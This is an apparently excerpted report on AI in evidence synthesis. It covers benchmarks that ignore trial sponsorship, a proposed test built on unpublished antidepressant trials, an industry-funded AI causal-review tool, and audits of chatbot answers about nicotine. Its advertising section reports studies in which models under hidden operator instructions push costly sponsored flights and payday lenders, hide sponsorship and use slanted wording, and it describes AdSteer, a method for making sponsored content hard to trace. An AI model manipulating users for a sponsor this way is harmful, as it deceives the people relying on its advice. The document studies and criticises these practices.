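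The ROBoto2 system finds the paragraphs closest in meaning to each of RoB 2's 22 questions and gives them to a model. In one example, the question was whether the people caring for patients knew who was receiving fluticasone furoate, a GlaxoSmithKline nasal spray. One retrieved paragraph mentioned that GlaxoSmithKline supplied both the spray and the placebo. The model therefore received evidence of the company's involvement, but none of RoB 2's questions are about such involvement.

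*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow RoB 2's rules for turning answers into ratings. A program can check this by comparing a model's ratings with the model's own answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 98.9% of the follow-up questions correctly, answering those that applied and skipping those that did not, but only 45% of its complete assessments followed the rules at every step.

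The drop that Huang and colleagues describe as catastrophic is about what one would expect from multiplying the rates for the five domains. Gemini's ratings matched its answers in 95%, 58%, 88%, 97% and 99% of cases, and the product of those figures is about 47%. The lowest figure, 58%, was for the domain on departures from the intended treatment. Software can avoid the problem by applying the rules to the model's answers, as ROBoto2 does. The check on Gemini's ratings measures only whether they follow from its answers, so a model could get every fact about a trial wrong and still pass.

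Another benchmark, CochraneForest, tests whether a model can read a trial's result. Pronesti, Bettencourt-Silva and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Query-driven Document-level Scientific Evidence Extraction from Biomedical Studies*. They built it from 202 forest plots, charts that show each study's estimate and confidence interval on a separate row. The model reads the papers from one study and decides whether the result favours one treatment, the other or neither. The correct answer comes from the confidence interval in the chart. If a company's drug did better than a rival given at half its usual dose, the correct answer would still be that the result favoured the company's drug.

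Newer systems combine several of these tasks. *AutoForest* (2026) describes one that extracts results from papers, rates their risk of bias and draws the forest plot. Even without errors, its plot would show only the trials it was given.

### MedEvidence and scepticism towards weak studies

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano et al., 2025) tested whether models reach the same conclusions as reviewers who used the same studies. Its benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. For each question, the model receives the relevant abstracts, or full papers where they are free to use, and chooses one of five answers: the outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, the effect was uncertain, or the data were insufficient.

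The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions. Models did better when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain, and worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect". Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models, unlike experts, lack scepticism towards low-quality findings. Prompting the models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence did not help.

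In the same test, DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study individually supported the review's conclusion, but only 41% of the time when none did. Two problems weaken this as evidence of poor scepticism. Several small trials can each be inconclusive and still show a clear effect when pooled, so some of the errors may reflect poor arithmetic. DeepSeek V3 also judged whether each study supported the conclusion. If it misread a study, it would label that study as disagreeing and would probably also get the review's question wrong. The second problem doesn't affect the poor results on uncertain effects.

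A model that learned to be more sceptical of weak methods would be better at judging some industry research, such as small unblinded trials. But company trials are often larger and better blinded than independent ones, so the model might discount the independent trials more.

The table shows what a system had to do in each test to score well.

| Test | What the system had to match | Would noticing the sponsor raise its score? |
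|---|---|---|
| Nyrhi and colleagues | Published RoB 1 and RoB 2 ratings | Rarely. Some reviewers record funding under "other bias" in RoB 1, but RoB 2 has no such category. |
| Wang, Murad and Rajjo | ROBINS-I ratings on which two human teams agreed | No. The tool has no domain for funding. |
| RoBBR | Reviewers' ratings in six categories of bias | No. None of the categories covers funding. |
| ROBoto2 | Experts' answers to RoB 2's questions | No. |
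| Huang and colleagues | RoB 2's rules and the sentences that reviewers quoted | No. |
| CochraneForest | The direction of each study's result | No. Discounting a sponsored result would lower the score. |
| MedEvidence | The review's conclusion | Only if the sponsor had affected the reviewers' conclusion. |

Most of the models tested date from 2024 or 2025. Current models would probably score higher, but that would not change what the tests measure.

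### When the reference answer leaves out the sponsor

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 trials with human RoB 2 ratings, and testers try three agents on it:

- Agent A reproduces all 100 ratings and never mentions a funder. It scores 100%.
- Agent B reproduces all 100 ratings, names the funder of each trial and lists three registered trials that nobody published. It also scores 100%.
- Agent C raises 12 company-funded trials from low risk to some concerns because the company controlled the analysis. It scores 88%.

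Reviewers disagree about whether these ratings should consider funding, so it is unclear whether Agent C should lose marks. Agent B is clearly more useful than Agent A, but both get the same score on the benchmark.

The reference review can also be wrong. The published antidepressant trials exaggerated the drugs' average effect by about a third. If a benchmark took its answers from a review that pooled only those trials, an agent would get full marks for repeating the exaggerated figure and lose marks for getting closer to the truth by also using the FDA's files.

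Cochrane reviewers often search for unpublished data, so their reviews should be less vulnerable to this. But how researchers select reviews for benchmarks can remove that advantage. Polzak and colleagues used a review only if PubMed had at least an abstract for every study, while CochraneForest includes a review only if every study's full text is free to read. Both rules are practical because a model needs text to read, but they also tend to exclude reviews that relied on unpublished company trials, which are the ones that could show how much those trials matter.

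Testers could look for reference reviews that handle funding well, but these are scarce. *Mapping and appraising evidence syntheses of resuscitation training for healthcare professionals* lists the 16 items of AMSTAR 2, a checklist for appraising systematic reviews. Item 10 covers whether the reviewers reported who funded the studies they included, and item 16 covers whether they reported their own conflicts of interest.

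*The association between hearing loss in adults and cognitive outcomes* used AMSTAR 2 to appraise reviews on that subject. All of the reviews failed the item on study funding, although most declared the reviewers' own conflicts of interest. *Shuxuetong injection for ischemic stroke*, an overview of reviews, found that fewer than half of them met the study funding item even partially. A benchmark based on reviews like these would contain few correct answers for checking what an agent reports about funding.

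### A test that includes a funding question

At least one recent test scores models on how they assess study funding. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (Adam, Agai and colleagues, 2026) uses the Navigation Guide, an appraisal tool for environmental research. One of the tool's questions is whether a study received support from a company or anyone else with a financial interest in the exposure. GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3 answered this question and seven others for 128 papers on PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

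GPT-5-mini gave the same rating on the funding question in all five runs for 90% of papers, the highest consistency for any of the eight questions. A model can often answer a question about funding by reading one explicit sentence, and models have handled this kind of task well before. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* reports that models were more than 85% accurate in an earlier study with a simpler tool based on explicit text. Testers could therefore probably add a funding question to other benchmarks fairly easily.

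The PFAS test is weak evidence that a model can detect a sponsor's influence. Across all eight questions, the human reviewers gave 982 ratings of "low" or "probably low" risk and only 25 of "probably high". A program that always answered "low" would have agreed with the reviewers on whether risk was low or high 97.5% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-5-mini. Even if all 25 "probably high" ratings had concerned funding, there would have been few sponsored studies for a model to detect.

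The human reviewers also selected the relevant passages for the models. Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, found that this can make a large difference. They gave four models 24 papers on whether a virus resembling one that causes breast tumours in mice causes breast cancer in people. A human evaluator had found 13 contradictions in the papers. GPT-5 found one of them when it had to read each paper in full, and 12 when it was given only the sections that contained them.

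Kokkas and colleagues also asked the models whether each paper showed any evidence of a conflict of interest. The models, especially GPT-5 Nano, often cited the paper's own declaration of no conflict to justify their answers. A declaration is some evidence, and a model that has only the paper may have nothing better. But the accurate answer is that the authors declared no conflict, since they may still have one. Many of the social media papers that declared no competing interests had authors with ties to technology companies.

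Some models also raised concerns for poor reasons. GPT-5 Nano flagged university funding as a potential conflict of interest. Gemini 2.5 Flash suggested that some authors might have an indirect commercial interest because their private laboratories had contracts with the US National Cancer Institute, a government body.

Across the whole questionnaire, the answers of GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano were statistically indistinguishable from the experts'. But only a small part of the questionnaire covered conflicts of interest, so a model could handle them badly and still have an excellent overall agreement score.

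Neither of these studies tested an agent that finds the evidence and writes a complete review. No published test appears to score such an agent using AMSTAR 2's item on study funding or TACIT, Cochrane's tool for conflicts of interest in trials. Hundreds of evaluations have been published, so such a test could have been missed.

### A test with known unpublished trials

To measure how well an agent handles industry bias, testers need a set of trials for which they know what the sponsors left out. Antidepressant trials are the best candidates, because Turner and colleagues have already compared the published papers with the FDA's files. A test could work as follows:

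1. Testers choose several drugs and collect every trial in the FDA's files, including the unpublished ones.
2. They add trials with other funders, because drug makers ran most of the trials in the files. These could be real trials or realistic invented ones.
3. They give the drugs, companies and researchers new names, since models have probably read about the originals.
4. They build a private copy of a trial registry that lists all the trials, with results for the unpublished ones.
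5. They give the agent the published papers and access to the registry, and ask for an ordinary systematic review of whether the drug works. The request does not mention funding.
6. They score the finished report.

Here is an invented example with ten trials of equal size. The effects are in standard deviations.

| Trials | Funder | Effects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five published | Manufacturer | 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.40 |
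| Two published | Public agency | 0.25, 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Three unpublished | Manufacturer | 0.10, 0, −0.10 | 0 |

The seven published trials have an average effect of 2.40 / 7, or 0.34, while the average for all ten is 2.40 / 10, or 0.24. Testers would give four separate scores.

**Reporting funders.** The agent gets one point, up to seven, for each published trial whose funder it correctly names in the report. If a paper does not identify a funder, the correct answer is "not stated", and "no conflict" or "independent" gets no point.

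**Finding missing trials.** The testers record how many of the three unpublished trials the agent finds, and how many of the trials it lists as missing are in fact unpublished. An agent could wrongly list a trial as missing if its paper appeared under a different title. If the agent lists four trials and three are correct, it has found all the missing trials, but a quarter of its list is wrong.

In a sensitivity analysis by funding, the agent should average the trials separately for each funder, which gives 0.40 for the manufacturer's published trials and 0.20 for the publicly funded ones. It should then repeat the analysis with the unpublished trials included. The manufacturer's average falls to 2.00 / 8, or 0.25, so the gap between funders shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05. An agent that did only the first analysis might conclude that the company had conducted its trials badly, when most of the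 gap came from selective publication.

One measure is whether the agent avoids downgrading sound trials. Suppose four of the manufacturer's five published trials have concealed randomisation, good blinding and nearly complete follow-up. The agent should rate all four as low risk of bias, because their results are accurate. If it rates every company trial as high risk, it scores zero on this measure, even if it does well on the others. Testers could check whether the funder's name caused a high-risk rating by swapping the funders' names and running the test again.

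The four scores should stay separate because an average could make agents with different problems look equally good. One agent might name every funder but fail to find any of the missing trials, while another finds the missing trials but rejects all company research.

The agent's main estimate would also help to show whether it had passed on bias or made it worse. If the agent reports an effect of 0.34, it has passed on the bias in the published trials. If it drops the two publicly funded trials and reports 0.40, it has made the bias worse. If it uses all ten trials and reports 0.24, it has corrected the bias.

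The test needs some sets of trials with nothing missing, because otherwise an agent could do well by always warning about unpublished trials. In other sets, the missing trials should come from a university or favour the drug. An agent that assumes only companies withhold results, or that every missing trial is negative, would then make mistakes that testers could count.

Each agent should do the review several times with the ordinary request and several more times with instructions to investigate funding and missing trials. If it succeeds only with the instructions, it can investigate these things but doesn't do so unprompted, and adding the instructions to a standard prompt might fix much of the problem. Experienced human reviewers should do some of the reviews with the same materials for comparison, since many published reviews would fail the funding measure.

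Testers should finalize the questions and scoring before anyone adjusts the agent's prompt. Lai and colleagues found no report of this precaution for 99.8% of the tasks they examined. Without it, developers can keep changing the prompt until it works on the test questions, and the resulting score may be higher than the agent would get on new ones.

A second version with real drug names and web access would be closer to ordinary use. Turner and colleagues' newer set of trials would suit it better than the older set. Registration was less common when companies ran the older trials, so an agent would often have to find them in the FDA's files. One problem is that an agent might recall Turner's findings. If it did much better with the real names than with the disguised trials, the disguised result would be the better guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar drug.

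Even a perfect score would not show that an agent can detect other kinds of industry influence. The agent could find every missing trial and still fail to notice that a company had compared its drug with too low a dose of a rival drug. Testers could add trials with that flaw fairly easily. Ghostwriting would be harder to include, because an agent cannot detect it from the papers and the registry.

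## Reports of industry use of AI, and of what chatbots say about industry products

Benchmarks can show what an AI system does with a set of papers, but not what companies do with AI. Evidence on that comes mostly from individual cases, campaign groups and small audits of chatbot answers. Even a well-documented case doesn't show how common a practice is.

### The chemical industry's grant for an AI reviewer

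Tony Cox, a risk analyst who edits the journal *Risk Analysis*, has developed an AI tool that criticises causal claims in epidemiology, with funding from the American Chemistry Council, the largest US chemical industry association. The Guardian's *How a new AI tool could amplify doubt in pollution science* (2025) reports that Cox has done research for Philip Morris USA and the American Petroleum Institute, and that he chaired the US Environmental Protection Agency's clean air advisory committee during Donald Trump's first term.

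As with research on passive smoking, a critic of such research can always ask whether an unmeasured difference between more and less exposed people explains the result, and sometimes it does.

Cox (2023), in *An AI assistant to help review and improve causal reasoning*, describes how the tool reviews a paper:

1. The user divides the paper into six sections, from the abstract to the discussion.
2. A script has a language model list the abstract's claims that an exposure causes harm. If the model finds no causal claim, the review may end there.
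3. The script takes the model through the study design, analysis and results, collecting limitations and suggested changes. It saves each answer and inserts it into later prompts.
4. The model reviews the discussion and abstract in light of those limitations, then writes a summary for the user.

The prompts are mostly designed to find overstatement. For the discussion section, the model is told that the text "may contain unwarranted or inadequately supported claims" and asked for caveats. The prompts Cox quotes for the introduction, discussion and abstract include no check for understated risks. Cox explains the focus on overstatement by citing concerns that scientists increasingly leave out hedging words.

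Cox tested the tool on a study of 68.5 million older Americans. Wu and colleagues, who ran the study, linked long-term exposure to PM2.5 (fine particles in polluted air) to higher mortality and estimated that a stricter air quality standard would save about 143,000 lives in a decade. When Cox discussed the study with GPT-4 without the script, GPT-4 concluded that the study provided strong evidence of causation. With the script, it concluded that the call for a stricter standard rested on "potential biases, unverified assumptions, and key confounders".

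Cox presents the second answer as an improvement, but a review can be more critical without being more accurate, and the paper contains no formal evaluation. Cox personally judged most of the review's technical points sound, one wrong and several too weak. The review recommended propensity score matching, a way of comparing people with similar characteristics, even though Wu and colleagues had already used a version of propensity scores.

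### What the emails show

The Energy and Policy Institute, an advocacy group, obtained Cox's emails through public records requests and shared them with The Guardian. In February 2023, Cox asked ChatGPT whether PM2.5 causes lung cancer, and it replied that there was strong evidence. After asking more questions, Cox wrote to a group that included Rick Becker, a toxicologist at the council. Cox said ChatGPT had conceded that nobody knows whether current PM2.5 levels cause lung cancer, "but it was a struggle to get there!"

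In a similar dialogue that Cox published soon afterwards, ChatGPT first called the link between PM2.5 and mortality well established but later said that it was "not known with certainty". This was a small concession, because findings in epidemiology are rarely certain.

Cox later asked the council for $75,000 to write a paper about the tool and $80,000 to test it on submissions to the journal *Global Epidemiology*. Cox confirmed the council's funding to the newspaper, but not the amount. The journal test ended early because too few authors took part. In a May 2024 email, Cox wrote that "the real goal" was for the tool to do literature reviews. An ExxonMobil scientist tried the tool that month.

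The council's project page is consistent with this account. In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies to Develop a "Causal Research Assistant"*, Cox describes a 2024 expansion called AIA2, which reviews and compares groups of related papers on a chemical's health effects. The aim is to automate the analysis as far as possible, "ideally, entirely". A further expansion in 2025 was to apply the method to five to seven studies, or sets of studies, relevant to regulation. A paper on AIA2 followed in December 2025 (Cox, *An AI assistant for critically assessing and synthesizing clusters of journal articles*).

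The emails the newspaper quotes show that industry scientists were interested in the tool and had early access to it, but they don't show that the council chose the prompts or altered the results. Cox disclosed the council's funding in the 2023 paper.

About 400 people had tried the tool by June 2025. The Guardian reported that journals were testing it on submissions, but later corrected that claim. Authors can use it on their own drafts, but Cox says no journal he edits uses it in editing or peer review.

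### Honest criticism and manufactured doubt

Itai Vardi of the Energy and Policy Institute accuses the industry of using a machine to make its denial look neutral. Adam Finkel, a risk analyst at the University of Michigan, objects that Cox pushed ChatGPT only towards the conclusion that regulation is too protective. He points out that someone else could build a chatbot to look for under-regulation.

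Cox replies that the tool "has no axe to grind" and uses mainstream methods. Cox also denies advocating that governments wait for certainty, and gives a good example of why association is not enough. Repeated associations had led researchers to expect that certain treatments would reduce lung cancer, but they stopped an experiment in 1996 because the treatments increased it.

Cox is right that a criticism can be sound whoever pays for it. If Wu and colleagues handled measurement error badly, the council's funding doesn't change that. But a list of valid criticisms can still mislead, depending on which studies the critic examines and what standard the critic applies.

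The case against PM2.5 rests on several kinds of evidence. *Invisible exposure, visible harm*, a review of air pollution and heart disease, cites consistent results across populations, short-term experiments on volunteers, animal studies, and falls in mortality after pollution was reduced. It also reports that a reanalysis of Irish coal bans found clear reductions in deaths from respiratory disease, but less evidence of a fall in deaths from heart disease.

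A reviewer who considers each study alone can miss the strength of the combined evidence. Suppose five independent kinds of evidence are each three times as likely if a pollutant causes harm as if it doesn't. If the odds of harm start even, one kind alone raises the probability to 75%, so a reviewer could fairly call it inconclusive. All five together raise the odds to 3⁵, or 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. The true figure would be lower if the studies shared a flaw, which is a good reason to look for one. AIA2 could in principle do this better than the original tool, because it compares papers.

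Scientists also disagree in good faith about what counts as evidence of causation. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, warn that restricting the field to a single approach limits the evidence that scientists and public health officials can use. As chair of the clean air committee, Cox proposed that the agency exclude studies that did not show that changing an exposure would change the outcome. Chris Frey, an earlier chair, says this would have removed robust evidence of harm. A critic can hold a strict standard in good faith, but it matters whether the critic also applies it to research that helps the sponsor.

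Independent researchers could test Cox's tool for this in three ways.

A test of the tool could use 20 pairs of fictional papers with the same methods and equally precise estimates. In each pair, one paper would report that a chemical causes asthma and the other that it has no effect. If the tool recommended a more cautious conclusion for 18 of the papers reporting harm but only four of those reporting no effect, it would be applying a double standard. This could happen because the tool has a step that can end a review when the model finds no causal claim. Studies that find no effect can also have serious flaws, such as too few participants or poor measurement of exposure.

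The researchers could test the tool on settled questions by giving it early studies of smoking and lung cancer and the studies that led to the failed 1996 experiment. A useful reviewer would find more serious problems in the second group. If the tool produced similar lists of caveats for both, regulators could not use those lists to decide which findings to trust.

Even a fair AI tool can mislead readers if its sponsor uses it selectively. Suppose the tool finds six real flaws in every study it reviews, and a company publishes reviews of ten studies that found harm but none of ten that did not. Readers would see 60 flaws in the studies that found harm and none in the others, even though both groups had just as many. Publishing the rule for selecting papers in advance, and every review afterwards, would largely prevent this.

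The choice of papers in the published examples is not reassuring, since Cox used the tool on studies that linked PM2.5 to mortality and gas stoves to childhood asthma. *The gas stove-childhood asthma kerfuffle*, a 2023 critique of the gas stove research, likewise offers a checklist for studies that estimate substantial harm from everyday exposures. But Cox published the main prompts, so other researchers can adapt them and run these tests.

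### Claims about tobacco companies and AI

There is much less evidence that tobacco companies are influencing AI. In *Big Tobacco May Be Influencing AI-Generated Content Online*, STOP, a group that campaigns against the tobacco industry, lists several concerns, some better supported than others.

| Claim | Evidence that STOP gives | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots may repeat industry-linked research and publicity | Decades of such material are online | The route is plausible, but STOP gives no example of an affected answer |
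| The industry may be promoting its products on Reddit, which AI developers use as a source | Posts about nicotine pouches increased from 2019 to 2021, and over half were positive | People discussed pouches favourably. STOP says an industry link is difficult to prove |
| The industry may use bots to distort tools that monitor public opinion | Warnings from researchers | A possible risk |
| A language model for the tobacco industry could recommend products and flavours | A Canadian company is reportedly developing one called Tobacco Titan | Someone plans to sell such a tool, which is not evidence of misinformation |

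STOP also says research suggests tobacco companies are using AI tools to help spread misinformation, but none of its examples shows a company doing this. The group's concern about old industry research is the most credible, because a chatbot could retrieve an industry-funded review from the 1990s without any new campaign, even if the company that paid for the review no longer exists.

Auditors could check this in the same way as for retracted papers, by removing industry-linked papers from a chatbot's search results and seeing whether its answers change.

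### When chatbots overstate the risk of a product

A small, informal audit in 2026 found errors in the opposite direction. The auditor asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok ten questions about smoking and nicotine, such as whether vaping is safer than smoking and how best to quit. All four correctly answered that vaping is safer. But 28 of the 40 answers contained at least one factual error, and the auditor considered the presentation of evidence at least slightly misleading in 35.

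According to the auditor, most of the problems made switching from cigarettes to other nicotine products look less worthwhile than the evidence suggested. The chatbots often compared vaping with using no nicotine when the question was about vaping and smoking. Seven of the eight answers about heated tobacco exaggerated the scientific uncertainty. One answer endorsed the myth that vaping causes "popcorn lung", a rare lung disease.

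These figures are rough. One person, who was not a clinician or tobacco researcher, wrote the scoring rules and marked the answers. The auditor asked each chatbot each question once, and two of the chatbots changed versions during the exercise. Some of the disputed framing was reasonable, since a smoker may want to know that quitting nicotine altogether is safer still.

Even so, the audit is a reason not to assume that errors about tobacco always help the industry. It is also hard to say whom these errors would help, because many tobacco companies sell both cigarettes and the alternatives. Discouraging people from switching could reduce sales of the alternatives but protect sales of cigarettes. The exaggerated uncertainty resembles manufactured doubt, but nothing in the audit suggests that a company caused it, and a cautious chatbot could produce the same answers.

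Summaries can also leave out an industry-funded researcher's side of a dispute. Environmental Health News' *New AI tool raises concerns over industry's ability to sow doubt* condensed the newspaper's article on Cox into a few paragraphs, with some help from AI. The summary included the critics' charge and a quotation from Frey, but none of Cox's replies. Either the editors or the AI could have left them out.

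### Advertising in AI assistants

A company can also pay to appear in an assistant's answers. In May 2025, Google extended advertising to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026.

Maier and colleagues tested whether models favour a sponsor when the business operating them wants them to. They repeated experiments by Wu and colleagues (a different team from the PM2.5 researchers) on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. In one experiment, hidden instructions told the model that it worked for a travel site sponsored by three airlines. The user could choose between a sponsored flight and one on a similar schedule at about half the price.

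| Result | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Recommended it after the user first requested a neutral comparison table | 1.0% | 0% |
| Mentioned a sponsored airline when the user had chosen another | 42% | 45% |
| Did not clearly disclose the sponsorship when mentioning that airline | 72% | 69% |
| Promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress | 95.8% | 100% |

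The payday loan result mainly shows that the models did not refuse, because their instructions were to promote the sponsors. A program counted any mention of the lenders as promotion, although a manual check suggested that this inflated the count by less than 2%. The results do not show how ChatGPT or Google's search presents real advertisements.

Maier and colleagues found that small mistakes in such audits can greatly change the results. In their first attempt, models appeared to recommend the sponsored flight only 4.7% of the time because the AI judge had too little space to finish its reasoning. It returned no verdict, so the program recorded every answer as unclear.

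The comparison table works well for flights because the user can see both prices. It would help less with a medical question, because a table comparing two drugs could omit an unpublished trial or a side effect, and the doctor might not notice.

Models can also favour a sponsor through their choice of words. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), some chatbots were asked to persuade users to choose sponsored books. The models used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others, and their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer. They added caveats and warnings mainly to unsponsored books. Disclosing the sponsorship made little difference to these tactics, and models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

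An assistant that described drugs this way could quote every trial accurately and still favour one manufacturer, for instance by listing a rival drug's side effects in more detail. None of these experiments involved medical evidence or an assistant for doctors, so they can't show how often this happens. But they do show that users need to know who pays for the assistant as well as who funded the studies it cites.

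Some advertising methods would make such influence hard to trace. In *AdSteer*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose changing word probabilities as a model writes, so that sponsored content becomes "a natural part of the response". An auditor who checked the instructions and the retrieved papers might find nothing unusual. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) examines how well software detects advertisements blended into an assistant's answer when their style varies.

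### Using AI to search company archives

Researchers are also using AI to expose industry influence. Daniel Akselrad and Robert Proctor at Stanford University built INDRA, which searches documents from tobacco, fossil fuel, chemical and other companies. One of its collections, the Industry Documents Library, contains about 150 million pages.

With INDRA, a researcher selects a set of documents, up to roughly the length of five scholarly books, and asks questions about them (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026). INDRA uses Anthropic's Claude to answer, but the model cannot search the web. A separate program, which does not use a language model, checks each quotation against the scanned text. INDRA also labels statements that come from the model's training or go beyond what the documents say.

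The developers compared INDRA with Claude Sonnet 5, which ran without these safeguards. When Sonnet had no documents, 65% of its answers contained quotations that the developers could not verify. When both systems had the same documents, their results were much closer.

| Measure | INDRA | Sonnet 5 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotations | 0 of 3,643 | "A handful" |
| Real quotations credited to the wrong document, small document set | 0.5% | 5.1% |
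| Real quotations credited to the wrong document, large document set | 0.6% | 9.2% |

In a separate test, the unprotected model's quotation accuracy fell from 96% to 61% as the text approached a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), twice the 500,000 at which INDRA stops.

The zero is impressive, but it is partly a result of INDRA's design, which removes quotations that its checking program can't find. The developers also ran the tests themselves. However, INDRA links to the original documents, so other researchers can check individual quotations.

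A model can quote a document accurately and still misinterpret it. Akselrad and Proctor describe a "gullibility problem", in which the model treats what companies wrote about themselves as true. Given extracts from Exxon's employee magazines, INDRA generated the conclusion that Exxon took climate change seriously as a subject of active debate. The developers regard this as naive, given other evidence that the company was campaigning against the scientific consensus. An assistant given only a sponsor's published papers could make a similar mistake.

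They also warn that a user's early questions can influence a model's later answers. This applies to Cox's long conversations with ChatGPT and to a historian who starts by asking how a company deceived the public. The choice of documents can also influence the answers, since a set containing only incriminating memos will probably produce an incriminating summary.

INDRA combines authors' published disclosures with company files, so it can find ties that a disclosure statement leaves out. For example, Colin Berry, who later signed the editorial defending the glyphosate review, published a paper in 2010 that cast doubt on a link between the weedkiller paraquat and Parkinson's disease. Syngenta, which makes paraquat, had stated in a confidential 2009 presentation that it had consulted scientists under the guidance of Berry and a colleague, that they had found no link, and that a publication would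 follow in 2010. Akselrad and Proctor report that Berry did not disclose this work.

INDRA could make that connection only because lawsuits had made Syngenta's files public. The presentation does not show whether the paper's conclusion was wrong.

INDRA's developers have interests of their own. Proctor is an expert witness for people suing cigarette makers, and the project's funders include a foundation for environmental protection. The developers disclose both, and Anthropic provided no funding. As with Cox's tool, the best response is to check INDRA's output against the original papers and documents, including those that do not support the developers' views.
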